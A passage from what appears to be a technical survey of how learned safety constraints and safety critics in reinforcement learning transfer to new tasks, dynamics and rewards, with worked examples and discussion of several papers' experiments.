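The bound that Yue and colleagues prove for changed dynamics depends on the angle between the old transition law $P$ and the new one $P'$, with the true cost function $c^*$ unchanged. They score behaviour by its reward, minus a penalty for cost, plus a bonus for entropy. Take the behaviour that is best in the target under the true cost, and score it with the learned cost $\hat c$ instead. It falls short of the best possible score by at most

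$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{d_1^2\,\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P,P'),\;\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}\right\}.$$

The published formula halves the first term inside the brackets, but the last step of the proof supports only the version given here. The terms have the following meanings:

- $d_1$ is the distance between $\hat c$ and $c^*$, ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best under $P'$.
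- $\theta_{\max}(P,P')$ is the largest angle between the two transition laws.
- $\varepsilon_1$ is the shortfall that the learned cost already produces with the target's reward under the old transition law.
- $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants that depend on the discount factor, the weight of the entropy bonus and how rarely a policy may visit a state. $\sigma$ also depends on the size of the problem and of the rewards.

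In the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the harmless reward changes in the set $\mathcal U$ form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, which tilts when the transition law changes. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures the greatest tilt. When it is zero, the old and new laws have the same harmless changes. As it grows, an error in the learned cost that did not affect behaviour under the old law can begin to do so under the new one.

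For example, suppose a robot has two rooms and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work in the source, and $\gamma=0.9$. If "move" fails half the time in the target, the angle is only 2.7°. If it never works, the angle is 42°, and if the two actions swap roles, it is 84°. A large drop in reliability therefore counts as a small change by this measure.

The constants are a bigger obstacle than the angle. The paper's gridworlds had 49 cells, eight actions and $\gamma=0.7$. If we set the entropy weight and the two constants for the size of the rewards to 1, and assume the most favourable visiting frequency, the formula multiplies $\varepsilon_1$ by about $5\times10^{14}$. Unless the learned cost is almost perfect under the old dynamics, this term is far larger than the one with the angle. The theorem helps identify what matters, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular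 constraint is safe to transfer. It also bounds the loss in score, not the number of violations.

The theorem also doesn't cover the example of the car and the wall, because it assumes that every policy visits every permitted state. If the true constraint forbids only the wall, the permitted states include those from which the car can't stop in time, so every policy sometimes crashes and none satisfies the hard constraint. If the true constraint forbids the whole tube, which includes those states, it changes with the brakes, but the theorem requires it to stay the same.

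### Recovering the failure set

The two-car paper proposes two remedies but tests neither. The more direct one is to learn a constraint from each of several systems and forbid only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, but it excludes any state from which at least one system could have avoided failure. There is some precedent in reward learning. Yue and colleagues note that researchers have already learned rewards from several experts who share a reward but have sufficiently different dynamics.

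The choice of systems matters more than their number. When the tubes are nested, their intersection is the smallest tube, so demonstrations from the most agile system would have been enough. Combining systems helps when they have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another turns well.

Intersecting learned constraints also reduces false hazards but increases missed dangers. Suppose three constraints make independent errors, and each wrongly forbids 20% of the safe space and misses 5% of the failure set. Their intersection wrongly forbids only 0.8% of the safe space but misses about 14% of the failure set, because it forbids a state only if all three constraints do. This is a bad trade where missed dangers are the more serious error, and each extra system makes it worse. Even with a perfect intersection, the target system would still have to compute its own backward reachable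 tube.

The other proposal is to learn the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the constraint on the car can use only its distance from the wall, and not its speed, then an expert who sometimes parks close to the wall shows that short distances are allowed, and the learned constraint is only the wall itself. But if the expert always stops 10 metres short, those 10 metres become part of the constraint. Leaving out speed would also be a mistake if the failure set depends on it, as when a robot may touch a person gently but must not strike them. The researchers add that the target system must be able to match the expert's behaviour on the chosen features, which a much less agile machine may be unable to do.

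Anwar and colleagues came closest to testing this when they successfully transferred a constraint on coordinates alone from the simulated ant to the Point robot, but they did not compare it with one that also used speed. To isolate the effect of the dynamics, researchers could use the agile and sluggish cars again, learn one constraint with heading and one without, transfer each between the cars, and count the collisions and unnecessary detours.

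## Penalties tuned to the source task's reward

A learned constraint stored as a penalty of fixed size can fail in a new task even when only the reward changes. The penalty needed to deter an agent depends on how much the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and a new reward changes that gain.

### Folding the constraint into the reward

Many methods for learning constraints run three nested loops. The outer loop chooses a cost function $c$, the middle loop sets the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the inner loop trains the best policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$. Kim and colleagues write this as a game, with $\pi_E$ as the expert's policy:

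$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

The cost function and the multiplier appear here only as the product $\lambda c$, so a learner could look for the product directly. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this gives the same solution, provided that multiplying any candidate cost function by a non-negative number also gives a candidate. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with two loops. The learner adds a penalty to the known reward and adjusts the penalty until no policy does better than the expert's. The penalty already includes the best multiplier for the source task, so learning the product directly loses nothing on that task.

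Hugessen and colleagues tested the shortcut on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. They compared it with the three-loop method in the final version of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the simulated ant. Even a basic version of the shortcut broke the constraint less often on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four. Most of the improvement came from penalising the learner for assigning any cost to the expert's path, which the method assumes is safe.

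Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the simpler method can compete with the more complicated one. They tested every constraint in the task it came from.

The shortcut may also need less data. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. The bound for an explicit cost function is about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is about 11 times for the $\gamma$ of 0.7 in their gridworlds and 10,000 times for a $\gamma$ of 0.99. The explicit method needs the extra samples to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, because the constraint must forbid those actions. Its bound grows further if a forbidden action earns only slightly more than the expert's. Since these are upper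 bounds, the real difference could be smaller.

### The two-path example

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can take an unsafe path worth 2 points or a safe path worth 1. The expert takes the safe path, and the learner explains this with a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state. The target task has the same hazard, but the unsafe path is now worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5.

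| Task | Unsafe path, after the penalty | Safe path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Target | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe |

A penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds the difference in reward between the two paths. That difference is 1 in the source task and 2 in the target task, so any penalty between 1 and 2 fits the demonstrations but fails to deter the agent in the target task. A hard constraint on the unsafe state works in both tasks because it applies regardless of reward.

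They also give a version on a ten-cell grid, with $\gamma=0.7$, a goal worth 10 and a penalty of 3 on one forbidden cell. At the cell where the two routes split, stepping into the forbidden cell is worth 1.9 and going round it is worth 2.4. In the target, the goal is worth 20 and moves from some cells are unreliable, which changes these values to 6.8 and 4.0. Doubling the reward would have been enough by itself to make the forbidden route the better one, since it raises the penalty needed to prevent this from 2.5 to 5.

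In the source task, the penalty makes the forbidden action worse than each alternative by some margin. By their theorem, the penalty fails in the target task if the forbidden action's long-term value rises, relative to every alternative, by more than that margin. On the grid, the margin was 0.5, but the forbidden action's value rose by 4.9 and the safe action's by 1.6. Changes in the reward, the dynamics or the agent's later actions can cause such a shift. A less rewarding safe action can be enough, even if the forbidden action is no more rewarding than before.

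### When the penalty is too large

An engineer might respond by multiplying every penalty by 100. This works if the constraint is hard, moves are reliable, the penalties are in the right places, and no target task offers enough reward to outweigh the larger penalties. But if the constraint is soft, a large penalty makes the agent refuse risks it is allowed to take.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to bump into furniture at most 0.1 times per trip on average. In the source task, a shortcut would earn 10 extra points but has a 20% chance of a bump, so an expert that always takes the same route must avoid it. To explain this choice, the learner needs a penalty of at least 50 points per bump. Suppose it learns a penalty of 60, which makes the shortcut's expected penalty 12 points.

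The same penalty can be too large for one task and too small for another. In the target task, another shortcut earns 2 extra points with a 5% chance of a bump, which is well within the limit. But the expected penalty is 3 points, so the robot goes the long way round even though the constraint doesn't require it. Even a penalty of 50 would have had this effect. Yet if the original shortcut became worth 15 extra points, the robot would take it, although it is twice as risky as the constraint allows.

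### Tests with a fixed penalty

Yue and colleagues also tried penalties in the four gridworlds where their transferred cost functions had kept agents safe. The goal was worth 1 point in every source grid and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the four targets, where random moves were also twice as common. In the source grids, the penalties produced safe behaviour in fewer rounds of training than the cost functions did. In all four targets, agents with penalties kept entering forbidden cells. The learned penalties were only a few tenths of a point, too little to outweigh a goal worth 7 or 15.

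A further test on the first grid changed only the reward and used a soft constraint. The penalty kept the agent safe when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4 points, but not when it was worth 1.6 or more. The cost function kept the agent safe at every value tested, up to 2.

Another experiment used a simulated cheetah that had to stay out of part of its track. The target task raised all rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty method again learned faster in the source task but failed to prevent violations in the target task, while the cost function transferred better. The noise may have caused some of these failures, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the penalty.

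In all these comparisons, the penalty kept its old weight, whereas the algorithm using the cost function could set a new multiplier in the target task. The experiments therefore show that keeping the old weight is harmful, but not that the shortcut puts penalties in the wrong places. Hugessen and colleagues had already proposed reusing the learned function as a constraint and finding a new multiplier for each task. They argue that the shortcut would then transfer as well as the three-loop method, though they ran no transfer experiments.

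### One penalty for several tasks

Demonstrations from two tasks with different rewards don't always settle the right size for the penalty. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a penalty that suits both tasks may not exist, even if the learner knows both rewards.

The proof uses an agent that chooses between actions A and B and may use each at most half the time, so the only allowed policy is an even mixture. In the first task, both actions earn 1 point. The even mixture is optimal only if A and B are equally good after the penalty, so they need equal penalties. In the second task, A earns 0 and B earns 1, so B needs a penalty 1 point larger than A's, and no single set of penalties works for both tasks.

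Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method, because the method scales the learned constraint differently for each task. In the example, the learner could assign a cost of 1 to B and 0 to A, then use a multiplier of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. This works for the two tasks in the proof, but not for a third in which A earns 1 and B earns 0. The agent would then need a reason to avoid A, which no positive multiple of a cost on B can provide. The example limits both actions separately, so a learner needs two cost functions, each with its own multiplier.

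Even a penalty of the right size can leave an unsafe policy among the best ones. Once A and B are equally good, always choosing A scores as well as the even mixture but breaks the limit on A. Kim and colleagues return a random mixture of all the policies their constrained learner trained, rather than relying on a single one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a strictly convex regulariser, such as one that rewards varied actions, also removes the problem by making the constrained optimum the only best policy under the penalised reward. They warn that this penalised reward may not carry over to new dynamics or thresholds.

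Lindner and colleagues also tested shared penalties on grids of 100 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of them. None of their three versions learned safe policies, not even one that knew the reward behind every demonstration. In a driving simulator, they learned penalties from left and right turns at an intersection and applied them to driving straight on. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the cars usually avoided them, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations were much more frequent under the new reward than under the old ones, and they attribute this to penalties that were no longer the right size.

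### Separating the task from the constraint

If nobody knows the expert's reward, the learner also has to decide which part of the expert's behaviour comes from the task and which part from the constraint. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do this by subtraction. They first infer a total reward $r$ that explains the demonstrations. They then look for a task reward $r_p$ that explains as much of the behaviour as possible, using only features that an engineer has marked as relevant to the task. The remainder becomes the constraint:

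$$r_c=r-r_p, \qquad c=-r_c .$$

In a new task, they discard $r_p$, supply a new task reward and search for a new multiplier for $c$.

Their main test was carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The learner trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the only task features were the positions of the tray and the goal. The researchers then tested it in 6,000 simulated settings with that object and two new ones. Its success rate reached 89.1%, and its largest lead over the next-best method, by Malik and colleagues, was 72%. Several older methods had similar success rates when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations, but their rates fell sharply with new objects.

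To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the true task reward in 100 simple reaching tasks. The correlation was near zero for their method and much higher for the others, so the other methods' constraints still reflected part of the old task's reward. A real robot arm trained with their method also carried a T-shaped object, although its demonstrations used only the bar.

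The result depends on which features the engineer chooses. If an expert moves slowly to save energy but the task features include only position, the learner will make slowness part of the constraint. The opposite error is also possible, because the learner assigns to $r_p$ everything that $r_p$ can explain. A rule against moving the tray past a certain point concerns position, so the learner could treat it as part of the task and discard it with the old reward.

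### Soft constraints and explicit cost functions

When the constraint is soft, an explicit cost function also loses Yue and colleagues' guarantee for hazards common to both tasks. The guarantee relies on any positive cost being enough to forbid an action, which is true only of hard constraints. Under a soft constraint, the size of the cost matters, and the demonstrations may not determine it.

Discounting alone can expose the error. Suppose that $\gamma=0.7$ and the threshold is 0.015, as in the soft-constraint test above, and that entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1. In the source task, the tempting route enters the cell after 9 steps, so its discounted cost is 0.040 and the expert avoids it. A learned cost of 0.5 explains this equally well, because the discounted cost would be 0.020, still above the threshold.

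In the target task, the agent starts one step further back. The learned cost of entering is now 0.014, so the agent enters, although the true cost is 0.028, nearly twice the limit. The hazard, the dynamics and the reward at the goal are unchanged. If the learner had estimated a cost of 2, the agent would have refused to enter after 12 steps, when the true constraint would allow it.

A cost function still has one advantage over a fixed penalty. Yue and colleagues show that changing the reward does not directly alter a given policy's cost, but it does alter the balance between reward and penalty. The learned cost can still mislead if the dynamics change or if the best policy visits different states. Yue and colleagues recover a guarantee for soft constraints when the dynamics stay the same and the source task's best policies are also best in the target task, but in that case the agent could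 reuse its old policy.

### What a new multiplier can repair

Finding a new multiplier corrects the overall weight of a constraint. Kim and colleagues start with a multiplier of zero, train a policy, and then adjust the multiplier in the usual way before training the next policy.

The earlier example of an expert who may use the better of two actions at most 75% of the time shows how much the weight can change. The worse action earns nothing, and the expert has the same preference for varied actions as before. When the better action is worth 2 points, the right penalty on it is 0.9. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps that penalty in other tasks:

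| Value of the better action | Right penalty | Use with the right penalty | Use with the old penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 75% | Over 99.9% |

Re-tuning the multiplier fixes the cases in the first and last rows, because the learned cost there is wrong only in scale. But the procedure trains its first policy without a penalty, so the agent may break the constraint many times before the multiplier is large enough. Unless those violations are harmless, the search has to be done in a simulator.

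A new multiplier can't correct a learned function that assigns costs to the wrong states. If a real hazard has a learned cost of zero, no multiplier will deter the agent from it. If a harmless rug has a small learned cost, applied as a fixed penalty of 0.1, the agent will avoid the rug only when the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.1. But if the target task treats the learned function as a hard constraint, re-tuning keeps raising the multiplier until the agent stops crossing the rug altogether.

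Hugessen and colleagues restrict their learned function mostly to positive costs, so that it can only discourage the agent. Yue and colleagues define penalties more broadly, as any change to the reward that makes the expert optimal. In the two-path example, a bonus of 1.5 for the safe path would fit the demonstrations as well as the penalty does. If a new task multiplied that bonus, it would draw the agent towards the old path even if that path no longer led anywhere useful.

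Soft constraints also need a threshold on the same scale as the costs. Doubling every cost makes a constraint stricter unless the threshold doubles too. A penalty that includes an unknown multiplier no longer matches the original threshold, so the engineer has to find a new one. For a single task, Kim and colleagues set the threshold to the expert's total cost under the learned function. Jang and colleagues use the largest cost of any single step in the demonstrations.

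Both choices put the threshold in the right units, but they may copy caution that the target task doesn't require. The expert in the delivery example avoided the risky shortcut and never bumped into anything. A threshold taken from the expert's total cost would be zero, and the robot would still refuse the shortcut that has a 5% chance of a bump. If the engineer instead knew that the limit was 0.1 bumps per trip, re-tuning would lower the multiplier to zero in that task, and the robot would take the shortcut.

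## Safety critics that are too cautious in a new task

Most constraints discussed so far were learned from an expert's demonstrations. An agent that learns from its own failures instead carries over a safety critic that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. The critic can overestimate this risk in a new task even if it was accurate in the old one, and an agent that relies on it then gives up reward without becoming safer.

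### How SQRL works

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning. Its critic satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk of one step through the risk of the next:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathcal I(s)+\big(1-\mathcal I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

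Here $\mathcal I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the dynamics of the source task, and $a'$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ takes next. Failure ends the episode. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ sets how much later failures count. With the default discount of 0.7 and risk threshold of 0.1, the agent rejects an action that makes failure certain six steps later ($0.7^6\approx0.12$) but accepts one that makes it certain seven steps later ($0.7^7\approx0.08$).

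Pre-training takes place where failure is tolerable. The agent learns the source task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied actions, so it experiences many kinds of failure. The agent also favours actions just below the risk threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies.

The critic then acts as a mask on the policy. For a threshold $\epsilon$,

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

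The agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

Fine-tuning on the target task starts from the pre-trained policy and collects data only with the mask applied. A penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, also discourages the policy from proposing risky actions. The published fine-tuning procedure updates the policy but not the critic.

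Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning stays within the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover every state and action in the target task, and that a safe action always exists. The first two assumptions may not hold when the task changes.

### Three simulated tasks

They compared SQRL with plain SAC, which had the same pre-training and fine-tuning but no critic, and with four earlier methods for safe learning:

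| Task | Failures while fine-tuning with SQRL | Return with SQRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past two lava pits, over a narrow bridge or the long way round | Fell in 1% of the time | Good, as with every method |
| Four-legged robot, sped up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second | Fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with SAC | Better than SAC |
| Robot hand turning a cube by 135° instead of 90° | Dropped the cube least often of all the methods | Worse than SAC |

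The researchers call the critic overly cautious in the cube task, but the lower return could also be a reasonable tradeoff for fewer drops. To tell which is true, they would have needed to check whether any policy could match SAC's return without exceeding the risk threshold.

### The estimate depends on who acts next

The next action $a'$ appears in the Bellman equation, so the critic's number describes an action together with whatever policy takes over afterwards. Suppose a robot can step onto a ledge. The step itself is safe, but a random policy falls off on the next step half the time, and a robot that survives that step is out of danger. With a discount of 0.9, the estimated risk of stepping onto the ledge is

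$$0.9\times0.5\times0.9=0.405 .$$

A careful policy never falls off, so with that policy acting next the estimate is 0. The ledge is the same in both cases:

| Chance that the next policy falls off | Estimated risk of stepping onto the ledge | Decision at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.405 | Reject |
| 20% | 0.162 | Reject |
| 10% | 0.081 | Accept |
| 0% | 0 | Accept |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) finds excess caution in *Recovery RL* (2020), a related method that switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high. During pre-training, Recovery RL's critic estimates risk as if the task policy will act next. That policy is still untrained and can't avoid danger, so the critic overestimates the risk.

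SQRL reduces this pessimism by evaluating the masked policy. On the ledge, the mask removes the action that leads to a fall, so only safe moves remain and the estimate for stepping onto the ledge drops to 0. SQRL also trains its critic on a small store of recent runs, which excludes the reckless early ones. In a test with the walking robot, keeping the critic up to date during pre-training significantly increased reward during fine-tuning. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gain to a less pessimistic critic.

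Their implementation solves only part of the problem. The critic rejects most safe actions at the start of training, so they take $a'$ in the Bellman equation from the unmasked policy after all. As a result, the estimate of 0.405 persists until the policy learns not to fall.

*FAITH* (2026) defines risk by the safest action available next, which a separate backup actor supplies. The ledge then counts as safe from the start, but this is correct only if something makes the robot choose the safe action when it gets there.

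A critic can also miss danger if it assumes that the robot will act carefully after the current step. Suppose every step of a new task carries a 5% chance of an immediate fall. The critic puts the risk of each step at $0.9\times0.05=0.045$, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so it allows every step. Over 20 steps, the robot has a 64% chance of falling. SQRL's proof excludes this case by assuming that any action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

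### Caution added on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, overestimate risk deliberately, so that the agent errs on the side of safety while it explores. Their training objective raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Setting its derivative to zero for one state and action gives

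$$Q(s,a)=\text{Bellman target}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_D$ is how often the action occurs in the data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=0.05$, an action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up only 5% of the data has its estimated risk raised by 0.45. If an agent brings old data to a new task, the actions that the new task calls for are often rare in that data, so they receive the largest increases.

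In five simulated tasks, the method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches, with similar or better reward. A stricter limit on failures made the agent learn more slowly. Each experiment trained and tested the critic in the same task, so the results don't show how much the added caution hurts performance when the critic is transferred to a new task.

### Unfamiliar ground

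Like inferred constraints, a critic's estimates depend on the dynamics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained critics for a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested them on uneven ground with stronger pushes. One version used a physics model to predict the robot's next state. In one run, its predicted safety value fell to about 0.5, while the value for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. The safety filter then corrected the robot's actions unnecessarily.

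Another version took the action as a direct input and needed no physics model. It handled pushes better but did worse when random noise often disturbed the robot's actions. On uneven ground, its main problem was missed dangers. It missed 17.6% of unsafe episodes, up from 8.0% on flat ground, while the share of safe episodes it classed as unsafe fell from 7.4% to 6.1%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports overall accuracies of 62% and 58%, which are too low to fit such small error rates.

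A neural network can overestimate or underestimate the danger of an unfamiliar state, and designers often choose to err on the side of caution. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) pushes the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above a set minimum. Ju and colleagues train five critics and give most weight to the pessimistic ones. If the five critics estimate the chance of staying safe at 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.72, but the average of the lowest two is 0.4. A filter that intervenes when the estimate falls below 0.5 would therefore intervene only if it used the lowest two. Many safe situations in a new task are unfamiliar, so this pessimism will trigger more false alarms there.

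### A threshold from another task

Srinivasan and colleagues choose the threshold and the discount during pre-training because tuning them in the target task would be dangerous. A harder target task may require a riskier step than the source task did. Suppose every way of turning the cube by 135° includes a move with a 20% chance of an immediate drop. With the default discount, the critic scores that move at $0.7\times0.2=0.14$ or more, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out the whole task, even if the robot's owner would accept the risk. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits with a threshold of 0.2.

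How far ahead the critic predicts also matters. Ju and colleagues got their best results by predicting failures over the next 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the critic tended to become too conservative on unfamiliar terrain, which lowered the robot's returns and sometimes its success rate.

### How masking hides the evidence

If the critic wrongly scores the ledge at 0.405, the mask stops the robot from stepping onto it. The robot then never records what a careful policy does there, so the estimate stays at 0.405 even if the critic keeps training on new data.

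Underestimates of risk tend to correct themselves. If the critic scores a dangerous action at 0.02, the agent takes it, fails and learns from the failure. Over time, an agent trained with masking therefore misses fewer dangers, though only after accidents, while its false alarms persist. The estimate for a masked action can still fall if the network generalises from similar states, or if the agent takes the action as a last resort when nothing passes the threshold, but neither is a reliable correction.

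Other safety methods produce similarly lopsided data. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy steps in when the task policy is about to do something dangerous. Most of the first recorded steps come from the safety policy, because the task policy still acts at random. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a bag-handling robot whose safety policy might never grasp the bag. If a critic is trained only on that policy's behaviour, its data contains few examples of the bag being dragged along the table, yet the filter uses the critic to evaluate that action.

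### Measuring the reward lost

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They trained a network to predict how many steps a state is from the nearest unsafe one. In the source task, a simulated robot pressed buttons in a set order while avoiding hazards. In the target task, it had to reach a goal among hazards.

With the old network frozen, the robot learned the target task faster than an ordinary constrained learner. But it ended with less reward than a robot whose network had learned from scratch in the target task. Mani and colleagues attribute this gap to the hazards being in different places in the two tasks. When they let the old network keep learning, the robot earned as much reward as one with a new network and met the cost limit sooner.

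The network in this experiment only gave the policy an extra input, so the policy could learn to ignore a bad prediction. It can't ignore a frozen critic used as a mask, so the critic's errors would probably hurt performance more. The results also appear as learning curves, which show the ranking better than the size of the loss.

A critic that judges task success rather than safety showed a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares a critic pre-trained on 64 robot tasks with a new one. The pre-trained critic gave a much higher success rate at first, but the new one caught up within one round of training and then overtook it, on both new scenes and new objects. The pre-trained critic may have lost some of its ability to learn, but the paper does not identify the cause.

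Agents also become too cautious without transfer. Mani and colleagues trained an agent on small island grids where entering the water ended the episode with a penalty. Early failures led it to rate every state as risky, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. In two robot tasks, they also found that Conservative Safety Critics kept safety costs lower than a competing method did but earned less reward.

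In one task from the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), agents trained directly under a cost limit stayed further below it than necessary, while agents that started from an unconstrained policy came closer to it. Starting from an unconstrained policy failed in the Point Goal task, where all but one of the methods exceeded the limit after the transfer. An agent's caution in a new task is therefore not enough to show that the transferred critic is at fault. Researchers also need to compare that agent with one trained from scratch in the same task.

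Even within one task, a cost penalty that suits one way of learning may not suit another. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports a penalty multiplier of about 1,500 for an agent that learned from recordings and about 0.65 for one that practised the task. The two agents used different algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. The paper warns that a badly chosen starting multiplier can stop learning or cause many violations.

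### Updating the critic in the target task

*Recovery RL* keeps updating its critic during the target task, and results from Mani and colleagues suggest that this can recover the lost reward. But the critic learns about new dangers only when the agent runs into them, and the mask still keeps the agent from trying actions that are wrongly forbidden.

An updated critic can also stop recognizing old dangers. As the agent improves, failures become rare in its recent data, so Ju and colleagues keep past failures in a separate store and draw 80% of each training batch from it. This keeps failures in the training data but can make the critic too cautious again. If 5% of all recorded states come shortly before a failure, a critic trained on such batches would estimate the risk in an average state at about 80%, unless something corrected for the imbalance.

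### Relaxing the threshold gradually

Another option is to start with a strict threshold and loosen it as the agent proves itself. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reset the threshold after every round of training:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big),$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable failure rate and $\hat V_C$ is the rate in the last round. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, the threshold is 0.0001 after a round with 2% failures and 0.0003 after a round with none. If failures exceed 3%, the threshold becomes negative, so no action passes and the agent takes the least risky one it can find. In the driving method of Huang and colleagues, the threshold at which the teacher intervenes likewise depends on how safely the student has driven recently.

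A good record under the mask is evidence only about the actions the mask allows. To let the robot onto the ledge, the threshold would have to rise above 0.405, which would also allow actions that actually carry a 40% risk, because the critic gives both the same score.

A cautious start need not last, however. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a conservative policy and improves on it. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the method roughly doubled the original policy's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training. It does need a suitable initial policy for the task.

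### Recomputing the cost with successor features

A more thorough remedy separates what a policy does from what its behaviour costs. Suppose that a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each step, and that reward and cost are weighted sums of these features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals it can expect:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w_c .$$

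When the costs change, the agent needs only new weights $w_c$ to recompute the cost of every policy it has stored. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, use this to choose actions in a new task. Written in terms of costs, their rule is

$$\arg\max_a\;\max_i\;\big[\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_r-\lambda\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_c\big],$$

where $i$ runs over the old policies. They estimate the multiplier $\lambda$ for the new task from how the old policies would perform there, without first training a policy on it.

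This method accounts for which policy the agent follows after the step. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the robot has fallen, and its cost weight is 1. The step onto the ledge then has a cost of 0.405 under the random policy and 0 under the careful one. If the agent has stored both policies and they would earn the same reward, it uses the cost under the careful policy and takes the step. If it has stored only the random policy, it is as cautious as before.

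Feng and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four rooms, a two-jointed arm and a robot moving among hazards. It generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods, and it earned more reward with fewer failures than methods that learned each task from scratch. Fixing the multiplier at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. The researchers didn't test whether the method also removed unnecessary caution.

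The method assumes that the dynamics stay the same, that the agent has a limited set of actions, and that some mixture of the old policies satisfies the new constraint. Feng and colleagues also bound how far the combined score for reward and safety can fall below the best possible score. This bound scales errors in the multiplier by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 when $\gamma=0.99$. If the multiplier is too low, the agent may accept a dangerous action that the old critic would have blocked.

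Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, trained an agent to walk around a diamond-shaped costly area in a simple maze. They then either replaced the diamond with a larger square or swapped the safe and costly areas so that the agent had to cross the ground it had always avoided. Retraining the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to adapt quickly to the square, and it also found a workable path after the swap.

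After the swap, retraining the whole network sometimes made agents worse if they had learned their features only from their own experience, which included little of the formerly costly area. Agents that had first learned features from random observations of the whole maze tended to benefit from the same retraining. Girstl and colleagues suggest that the first group had no good features for the places their old constraint had kept them from visiting. They compare learning from random observations first to giving a warehouse robot pictures of the empty building, so that it knows what the forbidden areas look like without entering them.

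## Hazards that the source task never contained

A constraint can fit all the evidence from its source task and still miss a danger in the target task, because the source data contained no trace of that danger. This can happen for four reasons, and more data from the same task would not help with any of them:

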